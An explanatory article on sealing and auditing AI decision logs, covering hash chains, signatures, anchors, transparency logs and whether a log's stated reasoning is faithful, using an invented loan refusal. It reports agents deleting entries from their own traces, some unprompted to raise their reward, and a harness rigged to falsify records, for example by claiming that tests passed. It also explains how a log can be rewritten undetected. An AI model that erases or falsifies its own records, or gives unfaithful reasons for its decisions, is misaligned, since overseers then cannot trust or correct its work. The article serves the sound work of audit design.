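# Integrity and correctness in AI decision records: what a sealed log shows about the reasoning it records

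## What a decision record contains and the separate questions it can answer

An AI decision record is the entry, or set of entries, that an organisation stores about one decision by an AI system. It contains the inputs, the model version, the steps the system took, the output and its time, and usually some text or code giving the reasons. Organisations keep these records so that someone who was not present can examine the decision later, for instance after a complaint. Many also seal them with a hash, a chain of hashes or a digital signature, which makes later changes detectable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, tool calls, outputs and traces of reasoning, and that the organisations deploying those agents add protection against tampering.

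The reasons written in a sealed record can differ from what actually produced the decision, even when the record is intact and complete and a rerun reproduces the decision.

### An invented loan refusal

In an invented example, a lender uses a language model to decide loan applications. One applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,300 a month on existing debts. The model refuses the application, and the lender's software stores a sealed record with the reason "debt-to-income ratio of 46% exceeds the 43% limit". The arithmetic is right, and the lender's policy does contain a 43% limit. But the model received the full application file, which included a clerk's note advising refusal. The stated reasoning (any text or code in the record that gives reasons for the decision) doesn't mention the note.

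| Field | Content in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Application number, date and time of the decision |
| Inputs | Application form, credit report, lending policy and clerk's note, with a copy of each |
| Model | Name, version and settings |
| Steps | The request to the credit bureau and its reply |
| Outcome | Refused |
| Stated reasoning | "debt-to-income ratio of 46% exceeds the 43% limit" |
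| Human override | None |
| Seal | A hash of this entry and a hash of the one before it |

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a schema with fields for inputs and their sources, the model and its confidence, human overrides, time and hashes. Ten fields are compulsory, including the output, timestamp and hash chain, but none of the ten records a reason for the decision. The schema requires a written rationale only when a person makes the decision or overrides the system. For machine-learning systems, Solozobov writes, it records the authorisation around the model's output but not the model's internal reasoning.

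A clinical format, *ClinGuard* (2026), divides each entry into an envelope and a payload. The envelope establishes that the entry is authentic and in its proper place in the sequence, but not that the reasons in the payload are correct. The payload, which an auditor reads, contains the context the system received, its proposal, the critique of that proposal and the action that followed.

### The model and the software around it

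A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Many current models write out some working before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and people commonly treat it as the model's reasoning.

An agent is an AI system that uses a language model to act. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments among the things agents do. The model only produces text, so other software must carry out the actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for this software, which calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened. In the loan case, the harness fetches the credit report, passes the file to the model, receives the refusal and writes the record. The harness can log a chain of thought only if the company that runs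 the model releases one, which it often does not.

### Four kinds of stated reasoning

The text in a "reasons" field may be the raw chain of thought, as the model wrote it. This is mostly available from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who host that model to return the raw text unless a request excludes it. In a survey from March, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as exposing theirs too.

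Customers of the leading closed models get at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, explains that a different model writes this summary. Newer models return no reasoning text by default. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer can store and send back for the next turn of a conversation but cannot read. OpenAI also withholds the text of its hosted models' reasoning from developers, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only a summary. A lender that builds on such a model can therefore seal everything it received and still have no more than a readable summary of the reasoning. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but the lender cannot check it against the original.

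A third possibility is a post-hoc rationale, a justification written after the decision was fixed. Sometimes the answer format alone produces one. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models real loan records from the lending platform LendingClub. The prompt asked for an estimated probability that the borrower would repay in full, then a brief explanation. A language model generates text in order, so each model had given its number before it began the explanation. The explanation might still be accurate, but it cannot have helped to produce the number. Brandes (2026) argues more generally in *Record Sufficiency* that reasons recorded later may be true, but a reader cannot tell them apart from a rationalisation.

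Finally, a separate explanation method may have computed the reasons, giving either feature scores or reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "debt too high for income". These are particularly useful to lenders because US credit law requires refusal notices to give reasons, as *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes. A common method, SHAP, switches an application's features between their real values and typical background values, records how much the model's output changes each time, and averages the changes over different orders of switching. AlMarri and colleagues applied it to loans with 21 features, using four random orders and five background profiles, which took about 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 model calls per explained loan.

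*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) illustrates how much each factor contributes to the result for one refused applicant. A credit score of 580 contributes −0.35, an annual income of $28,000 contributes −0.25, existing debt of $10,000 contributes −0.15, and length of employment contributes +0.10. A language model then turns these contributions into a sentence for the applicant.

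Such scores come from measuring the model's behaviour, so they do not depend on the model's own account of itself. They are still estimates, and different methods can give different results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk data, the feature that another method, LIME, ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. Readers of a record that lists "top factors" therefore need to know which method produced them.

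The invented sentence about the 46% ratio could have come from any of these sources. The lender's record has no field that identifies which.

### The questions, in the order an examiner asks them

Someone who receives the lender's record and must decide what it proves has six questions to work through.

1. Integrity: has the record stayed the same since the harness wrote it?
2. Completeness: does it contain everything it should contain?
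3. Truth at writing: did each entry match what happened at the time?
4. Reconstructability: does it hold enough to retrace or rerun the decision?
5. Faithfulness: does the stated reasoning match the process that actually produced the decision?
6. Soundness: was the decision right on its merits?

The questions come in this order for practical reasons. Rerunning a decision is of little use if someone may have altered the inputs, and testing the reasons for a decision is hardly more useful if nobody can retrace it. Nian and colleagues break auditability down slightly differently but also treat integrity as the foundation, and they argue that each of their conditions can fail while the others hold. An answer can also be "undecidable" instead of "yes" or "no". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) sorts claims about agents into supported, contradicted and undecidable, and asks auditors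 who return "undecidable" to name the missing record.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Dai and colleagues found a case in ordinary use where a record was unchanged but incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Nothing in the saved record is false, and a seal over it would verify.

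A record can also have an entry for every event and contain an error in one of them. Suppose the loan applicant paid $1,800 a month on debts, a ratio of 36%, but the harness misread the figure as $2,300. Every field would be filled and the seal would be valid. Brandes points out that any procedure that reads only the record must return the same answer for a true record and a false one of the same form. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as the applicant's bank statements.

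An accurate record may still lack the detail an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues describe a log that correctly notes an agent's database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see that the call happened but cannot reconstruct what it did.

Suppose the lender's record passes all these checks, and an examiner reruns the decision. The model refuses again and produces the same sentence about the 46% ratio. The rerun shows that the decision is repeatable, but not whether the ratio or the clerk's note led to the refusal, because both were in the file both times. Language models do respond to material that no lender would list among its reasons. In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of language models that decide loan applications, the loan's identification number influenced most decisions on the US data.

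Faithfulness and soundness can each occur without the other. If the applicant's ratio is 46% and the policy sets a limit of 43%, the refusal is right under the policy, even if the model was following the clerk. The unfaithful reason still matters, because the model may also refuse an applicant with a ratio of 38% and a hostile note, and record some other acceptable-sounding reason. If the record for that second refusal instead says "clerk advised refusal", and this is what moved the model, the stated reasoning is faithful but the decision is bad under the lender's own rules.

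Researchers who measure faithfulness also distinguish it from correctness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for chains of thought, counts flawed but genuine reasoning as faithful. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to disclose when a cue in the question influenced them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The training rewards a chain of thought that reveals the model's deference to the professor, and the model may still defer afterwards. A faithful record of a bad decision is useful to a reviewer because it shows where the error lies.

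### Faithful and plausible reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separate two properties of an explanation that earlier research had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

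Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge, however carefully they read an explanation, whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. If they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answers.

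The reason in the loan record is highly plausible. An examiner can recalculate the debt-to-income ratio and look up the limit, but both checks would give the same results if the model had simply followed the clerk. AlMarri and colleagues found a mismatch between what a model said about this ratio and how it appeared to use it. Asked how the ratio affects repayment, Gemma-2-9B answered "negative", as a loan officer would, but its SHAP scores suggested that high ratios raised its own repayment estimates. SHAP is itself an estimate, here from a sample of 250 loans, so the mismatch is evidence, but not proof, that the model's statement was unfaithful. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports similar contradictions on financial data.

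Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. Later work such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) has adopted this graded view. It fits the loan case well, because the ratio might determine most of the lender's refusals, with clerks' notes changing the outcome only for applications close to the limit.

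Suppliers of logging products do not always draw these distinctions. *What is an Immutable Decision Log?*, a web page that the software company JumpCloud updated in March 2026, promises "a tamper-proof record of an agent's entire reasoning process". In its example, an auditor investigates an agent that wrongly cut off a whole department's access to its systems. The auditor verifies the hashes, then reads the log and sees the logic that led to the mistake. The promise covers integrity ("tamper-proof"), completeness ("entire") and faithfulness ("reasoning process"), but the hashes are evidence only of integrity. How strong that evidence is depends on who computed the hashes and who else holds a copy.

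## Checking the seal

An examiner checks a seal by repeating the harness's calculations and comparing the results with the values in the log. There are five steps:

1. Put the entry into canonical form, a single fixed way of writing the same data.
2. Compute the hash of that form and compare it with the entry's stored hash.
3. Compare the entry's "previous hash" field with the hash of the entry before it, and do the same along the rest of the chain.
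4. Check the signature, using a public key from a source other than the log.
5. Compare the log with its anchor, a fingerprint of the log that an outside party holds.

The record of the invented loan refusal contains hashes but no signature, and the lender has not lodged an anchor, so an examiner could complete only the first three steps.

### Canonical form and hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, and finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice.

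The hash function works on bytes, so differences that mean nothing to a reader still change the result. Many logs store entries as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. One program might write `{"ratio": 46.0, "outcome": "refused"}` and another `{"outcome":"refused","ratio":46}`. These entries contain the same data but have different hashes. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives rules that turn both versions into the second one by removing the spaces between elements, writing every number in one standard way, and sorting the field names. The rules leave text strings unchanged, so an accented letter that two programs encode differently will still produce two hashes, even if it looks identical on screen.

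Other designs avoid JSON. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a prototype logging system for AI agents, use a binary format called deterministic CBOR. The examiner therefore has to know which format the harness used, and also exactly which bytes went into the hash. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, an experimental protocol for sealing records of individual AI decisions, specifies the calculation as follows:

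hash = SHA-256("AIREP/0.2/hash/decision" + line break + canonical entry)

The canonical entry here includes the previous entry's hash but leaves out its own hash and signature, which don't exist until the calculation is done. The label at the front gives the protocol version and record type, so the hash of a decision record cannot be used as the hash of another type of record.

A mismatch at this step can occur without tampering. AIREP's first version was ambiguous about which bytes the signature covered. Emek Can Doğru, who wrote an independent program for it, found that signatures following the alternative readings failed the official checks. An examiner who gets a mismatch should rule out such a difference in interpretation before alleging that anyone altered the record.

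### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so each hash depends on the whole log up to that point. The table shows an invented chain from the lender's log, with hashes cut to four characters. No entry comes before the first one, so its "previous hash" is a row of zeros.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another applicant, approved | 0000 | 3fa1 |
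| 2 | The refusal, with the clerk's note among the inputs | 3fa1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Another applicant, approved | 7c20 | b95e |
| 4 | Another applicant, refused | b95e | 18d4 |

Suppose the applicant complains, and an employee of the lender deletes the clerk's note from entry 2. The examiner recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets e607, but the stored hash is 7c20, so step 2 fails.

The employee could also replace the stored hash with e607. Step 2 would then succeed, but step 3 would fail at entry 3, which still gives 7c20 as the previous hash. Correcting that field changes entry 3's own hash, which breaks the link to entry 4. If the employee updates the remaining fields and hashes through entry 4, the four hashes become 3fa1, e607, 52ac and c1f8, and the chain verifies again.

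Someone could rebuild a chain of a million entries in less than a minute at the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured in their prototype, about 48 microseconds per entry for writing and chaining. A bare chain therefore reveals an edit only if the editor didn't rebuild the entries after it. It also can't reveal an edit to the last entry, because no later entry holds that entry's hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, one at a time, the chain exposed every edit except the one to the last entry.

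Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed a related problem, how to protect the log on a machine that an intruder might later take over. They had described the method in an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each link of the chain. After every entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. Hash functions cannot be run backwards, so an intruder who captures the current key cannot work out the earlier ones or forge entries from before the break-in. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, derives the others from it, and uses them to check the log.

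Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. Their method also assumes that the intruder can't reach the trusted machine. If the lender ran both machines, anyone there who had kept the first key could rebuild the whole log.

### Signatures and the operator's own key

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced a given signature. If the lender's harness had signed each entry, step 4 would have failed, because the employee in the example could still have recomputed the hashes but not signed them without the private key.

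The examiner should get the public key from outside the log, because a forger can generate a new pair of keys, sign the forged log and enclose the new public key with it. Under Abak's rules, a key that appears only inside a record gives no assurance about who wrote the record. The examiner must already have accepted the key as the producer's, for example because a regulator published it, and must check that nobody has since revoked it. Revocation counts even against entries dated before it, because the producer wrote the dates.

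These precautions do not help when the suspect is the lender, which holds its own private key. It can delete the clerk's note, recompute the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, and sign all three again. The new chain passes the first four steps, and nothing in the file shows that an earlier version existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting by recording a second branch that split off from the original log, with both branches valid. The prototype detected the substitution at all ten positions tested when it used anchors, and never without them.

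### Anchors and trusted timestamps

Suppose the lender had given the hash of entry 4, 18d4, to an outside party before the complaint. The rebuilt chain ends in c1f8, so the examiner would see that it was a different log. One hash is enough because the last hash in a chain depends on every entry before it.

A timestamping authority is one such outside party. The lender sends it a hash, and the authority adds the time and signs the two together. The result is evidence that the log existed in that form by that time. But the lender could have two versions of its log timestamped on the same evening and later produce whichever suited it. A transparency log makes this harder, because it keeps a list that others can inspect. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared these and other anchors by what the person verifying them must trust:

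| Anchor | What the examiner must trust | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed summary of the log, delivered to another party | The signing key | Holders of the public key |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Holders of its certificate |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Holders of the proof |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Anyone with the entry and its proof |

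They argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral intermediary. If the parties did agree on one, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. Either seems a better fit for a lender whose regulator can name an acceptable authority in advance.

Anchors protect only what the log contained when the operator lodged them. A lender that anchors its log at midnight can rewrite that morning's refusals until then. More frequent anchoring shortens this window but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain network, with one anchor for every 100 entries. At that rate, a system that writes one entry a second has a window of 100 seconds.

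The outside party also has to be independent. Abak, who calls this party a witness, requires a separate identity, a different key and an explicit decision by the verifier to accept the witness as independent. A different key alone is not enough, since one company can hold many. Even an independent witness might dishonestly sign two conflicting versions of the log. To detect this, examiners have to compare the versions the witness gave to different people.

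### Inclusion and consistency proofs

To check one disputed entry in a chain against the latest anchored hash, an examiner must process every entry in between, which is awkward when the log is long. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, replaced the chain with a form of Merkle tree. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates such a tree with four records. The logger hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and combines those two results into a single hash called the root. Changing any record changes every hash on the path from that record to the root.

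To prove that entry 2 is in this tree, the logger supplies the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The examiner hashes entry 2, combines that hash with entry 1's, combines the result with the hash for entries 3 and 4, and compares the outcome with the anchored root. This is an inclusion proof, and the supplied hashes are called siblings. The proof needs one sibling for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of entries covered. A log of 1,024 (2¹⁰) entries therefore needs ten siblings, which take up 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes, and they estimate that a chain might need 800 megabytes.

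An inclusion proof ties an entry to one root, but the lender may have issued several roots. A consistency proof shows that a later root extends an earlier one, with every earlier entry still in place and unchanged. In Crosby and Wallach's example, an auditor holds one root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The logger sends five hashes: one covering entries 1 and 2, one each for entries 3 and 4, one covering entries 5 and 6, and one for entry 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the hashes covering entries 1 to 3, treating the rest of the tree as empty, and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the auditor holds, the first three entries are the same in both versions, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading them.

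Someone has to ask for these proofs because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and some auditor must check every root the logger issues.

A transparency service is an organisation that runs such a log for others. *RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines SCITT, a standard architecture for these services. An organisation signs a statement and submits it. The service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt, which anyone with the service's public key can verify offline. The submitter may encrypt the statement, so a lender could register its decision records without revealing applicants' finances to the service.

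SCITT receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional. A receipt may therefore leave open whether the service has shown someone else a different history, so an examiner should ask for a consistency proof as well. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft proposal to use SCITT for AI decisions, would require both types and presents them as a way to verify that a log is complete. The proofs can expose the removal of a record that was once in the log, but not the absence of one that the harness never submitted. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's guarantees.

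### What the published assurance levels establish

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of an agent's records on a scale from 0 to 3, while Abak defines three assurance classes. The last column of the table shows how each grade applies to the lender.

| Grade | What it establishes | What the lender could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, none | Nothing | Edit any entry |
| Level 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Alter an entry's content, if the storage allows it |
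| Level 2, hash-chained | Editing an entry breaks the later links | Rebuild the chain |
| Level 3, signed | Outsiders can verify signatures without relying on the original system | Rebuild the chain and sign it again |
| AIREP-Core | The record has a valid structure and its hash matches | Fabricate a whole new chain |
| AIREP-Authenticated | Core, plus a valid signature under a key the verifier has accepted and nobody has revoked | Rebuild the chain and sign it again |
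| AIREP-Witnessed | Authenticated, plus a recent signed statement by an independent witness of the chain's latest hash and length | Falsify or omit entries before the witness signs |

The two scales overlap, but their top grades are not equivalent. Nian and colleagues do not require an outside anchor at any level, so the lender's rewritten and re-signed log would still earn Level 3, the highest grade. Under AIREP, the log would count as Authenticated but would fail the Witnessed check if a witness held the original hash. A supplier's claim to "Level 3" integrity therefore does not show whether its customer could have rewritten the customer's own records. Most systems fall well short of Level 3, and Nian and colleagues found only two approaches in their survey that protected records against undetected changes.

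Abak also distinguishes a check that failed from one that the examiner could not carry out, for instance because no trusted public key was available. AIREP labels the second result "withheld", and the record keeps whatever lower class it qualifies for. The lender's original record, with no signature or anchor, would be AIREP-Core and Level 2 at best.

None of the AIREP classes covers whether the record is true. "A valid signature does not make a producer honest," Abak writes, because someone with a valid key can correctly sign a false report. The lender could, for example, program its harness to leave out clerks' notes before computing the hash, and every seal would still verify.

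### What the examiner may write

Suppose the lender had signed its entries, a timestamping authority had stamped the hash of entry 4 at midnight on 3 March, and all five steps succeeded. The examiner could then write:

> "Entry 2 has not changed since the authority timestamped the log at midnight on 3 March, and its signature is valid under the lender's public key, which I obtained from the regulator."

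For the lender's original record, the most the examiner could write is: "The hashes in the file I received are consistent with one another."

Even the full check does not support any of these sentences:

- "Entry 2 has not changed since the harness wrote it." The lender could have rewritten it at any time before midnight.
- "The log contains every decision the lender made that day." The harness may have failed to record some of them.
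- "The applicant paid $2,300 a month on debts." The seal covers the figure in the record, whether or not it was right.
- "The lender sent the applicant a refusal." AIREP uses separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows it, the action and its effect, because evidence of one is not evidence of the next.
- "The model refused the application because the debt-to-income ratio was above 43%." The harness would have sealed any other reason in the same way.
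- "The refusal was correct." That depends on the lending policy and the applicant's finances.

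## Looking for missing and false entries

The harness writes each entry before hashing it, so the seal also preserves the harness's mistakes and gaps. An examiner who has checked the seal still has to test whether the log is complete and whether its entries were true when written. Financial auditors have long tested both. As Zhao points out, the auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes "completeness", meaning that the books include every event, from "occurrence", meaning that the events in the books happened.

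In an invented variation on the loan refusal, the model first approves the application, but its reply lacks a field that the harness requires. The harness discards the reply and queries the model again, and this time the model refuses. Only the second reply goes into the log. Every entry in that log is true and every hash verifies, but the applicant's complaint would look very different to an examiner who knew about the first reply.

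### How entries go wrong at writing

Such gaps can arise by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that rules on an AI agent's tool calls and enters each ruling in a hash chain. In a control experiment, Shaw set the service's database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then killed the database. Each of five runs lost the record of at least one decision that the service had already sent out, and together they lost seven. Every chain still verified, because removing the newest entries from a chain leaves a shorter valid chain. When the service saved each record to disk before it answered, Shaw found no such losses in 70 runs, which covered 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests.

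The log also contained decisions that had no effect. The service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after a two-second deadline. An auditor who read every "allow" entry as an action taken would overcount the actions.

Software that relays log lines between machines can lose some when it restarts. Agents can also remove entries. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments in which agents deleted entries from their own traces, both on request and unprompted when this raised their reward. An entry can also be present but false because of an ordinary mistake, such as the misread debt figure in the loan example.

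Nian and colleagues propose measuring completeness with an action coverage rate, based on whether the actions that matter appear in the record. To calculate it, an auditor needs to know how many such actions there were, and cannot get that number from the log alone.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao turns this difficulty into a proof. The proof rests on a simple model of an audit:

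- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out actions, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge these records.
- A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

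Suppose a log shows that an agent sent emails a and b, both with a person's approval, and the claim to check is that a person approved every email the agent sent. The log may be complete, or the agent may also have sent email c without approval and left it out. A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent email c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

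Signatures, hash chains and anchors do not change this result. Suppose the agent signs and chains its entries for a and b, then gives the latest hash to an outsider. Email c never entered the log, so it affects none of the signatures or hashes. The same holds whenever an unrecorded violation could happen without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it. A single violation contradicts the claim, provided that reliable records show both that the action happened and that it was not approved. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have revealed any violation.

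The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is generous. If the party could invent them, more histories would be compatible with the same log, so the impossibility result would still hold. Some contradictions would be weaker, because they rely on the party's own entry to show that it acted. The accuracy of the independent writer matters more in practice, since some omissions will go undetected if the gateway loses lines or some emails can bypass it. Zhao presents independent coverage as necessary but not sufficient for support.

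### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao applies the argument to a hypothetical case. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them out. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. An authorisation server records each approval, along with the recipient and a hash of the attachment. The firm claims that every such email in March met the policy.

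The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and contains three of these emails. The mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account, and the authorisation server has no approval that matches the fourth.

Zhao's verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable", although it looks like a violation. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao could reach a verdict if the gateway recorded which program sent each email.

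Another email does contradict the firm's claim. The gateway recorded its delivery, and the agent's log shows it was sent after a user confirmed it in the chat window. But the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval for it. The policy requires an approval on the server, so a confirmation recorded by the agent's own interface doesn't satisfy it.

### The promise of a "provably complete" trail

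The Verifiable AI Provenance Framework, Kamimura's draft for applying transparency logs to AI decisions, aims for "tamper-evident and provably complete audit trails", a goal that seems to conflict with this proof. The draft identifies a real problem, that auditors cannot tell a period without events from one whose events someone deleted. It proposes inclusion proofs, consistency proofs, sequence numbers and outside anchors as remedies.

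As with any transparency log, the proofs and anchors can expose an entry that was removed but not one that was never written, such as the discarded approval in the loan variation. The sequence numbers don't expose it either, because the harness assigns them as it writes entries, so they run from 1 to 4 without a gap. Numbering would help if another system assigned the numbers earlier. For example, if the lender's website numbered each application on arrival, a missing number would reveal a missing application, though not a discarded reply within an application.

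The draft states that auditors "can prove that they have received all records". This is defensible if it means all the records in the log, but not a record of everything that happened. Shaw quotes another draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. That draft says that whether every relevant action produced a record is a question "no check of records can answer". Kamimura's own draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted.

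### What deployed harnesses keep

Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it.

A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators mainly checked other properties, so the finding depends largely on the two models' reading. Thirteen of the frameworks come from a survey of coding agents, which may differ from the software a lender would build for itself.

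The team then tested whether a seal prevents a harness from keeping a false record. They added a hash chain to the record of aider, a programming harness, and modified aider to falsify that record. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

The SWE-agent harness produced incomplete records even without modification. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Of the 412 calls the model sent, 37 were not recorded. SWE-agent rejects replies with more than one tool call, which accounts for 21 of the missing calls. It rejected another 14 because they contained an argument it did not accept. The other two remain unexplained.

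The researchers found that only 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, but a reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is one of them.

### Whether careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false record. They took 115 records of programming runs and made an altered copy of each. In each copy, they either removed one passage, reworded one (for instance, so that a failed test appeared to pass) or inserted an invented one. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Each reader then judged one version without seeing the other.

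| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but raised false alarms on two in five genuine records. Claude had a far lower false-alarm rate but missed half of the alterations. The human readers missed more alterations than Claude and had a higher false-alarm rate.

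Omissions were particularly hard to detect. The researchers gave Claude and DeepSeek the false aider records and honest ones, and asked outright whether each was an accurate account of the run. Claude objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14, and to 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did much better on the invented paragraph, which Claude caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. That paragraph described a test run for which the record showed no output, a mismatch that a suspicious reader could notice.

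Reading a record is still useful for other purposes. The three models correctly identified the programming fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But each model overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of its citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A stronger model might catch more of the clumsy alterations, but by Zhao's argument even a perfect reader cannot detect an omission that leaves no trace.

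### A second writer

Dai and colleagues propose that a party outside the harness's control keep a second record of the same events. A harness can write anything in its own log, but it must call the model to get replies and act on its surroundings to get work done. The researchers placed a separate logging process at both points. It recorded every message between harness and model, as well as which programs started and which files changed, in a ledger that the harness could not write to.

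Two mechanical checks then compared the ledger with the harness's record. One searched the record for everything in the ledger, to find omissions, and the other searched the ledger for everything in the record, to find inventions and rewrites. Each record format needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines to divide the file into passages, and some formats also needed exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

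| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False aider records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records the rules were written on | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Held-out records, from runs with a second vendor's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Runs with a third vendor's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

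The result on held-out records is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. The 64 of 66 result is stronger evidence because they committed every rule before the runs. In 15 of those 84 unaltered records, the omission check correctly reported tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To test whether the rules were too lax to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the checks flagged all 199.

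They later added two more harnesses under the same rules and found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms. The scoring script, which was prepared in advance, could not read one harness's database format. Without a correction for this, the count would be 47.

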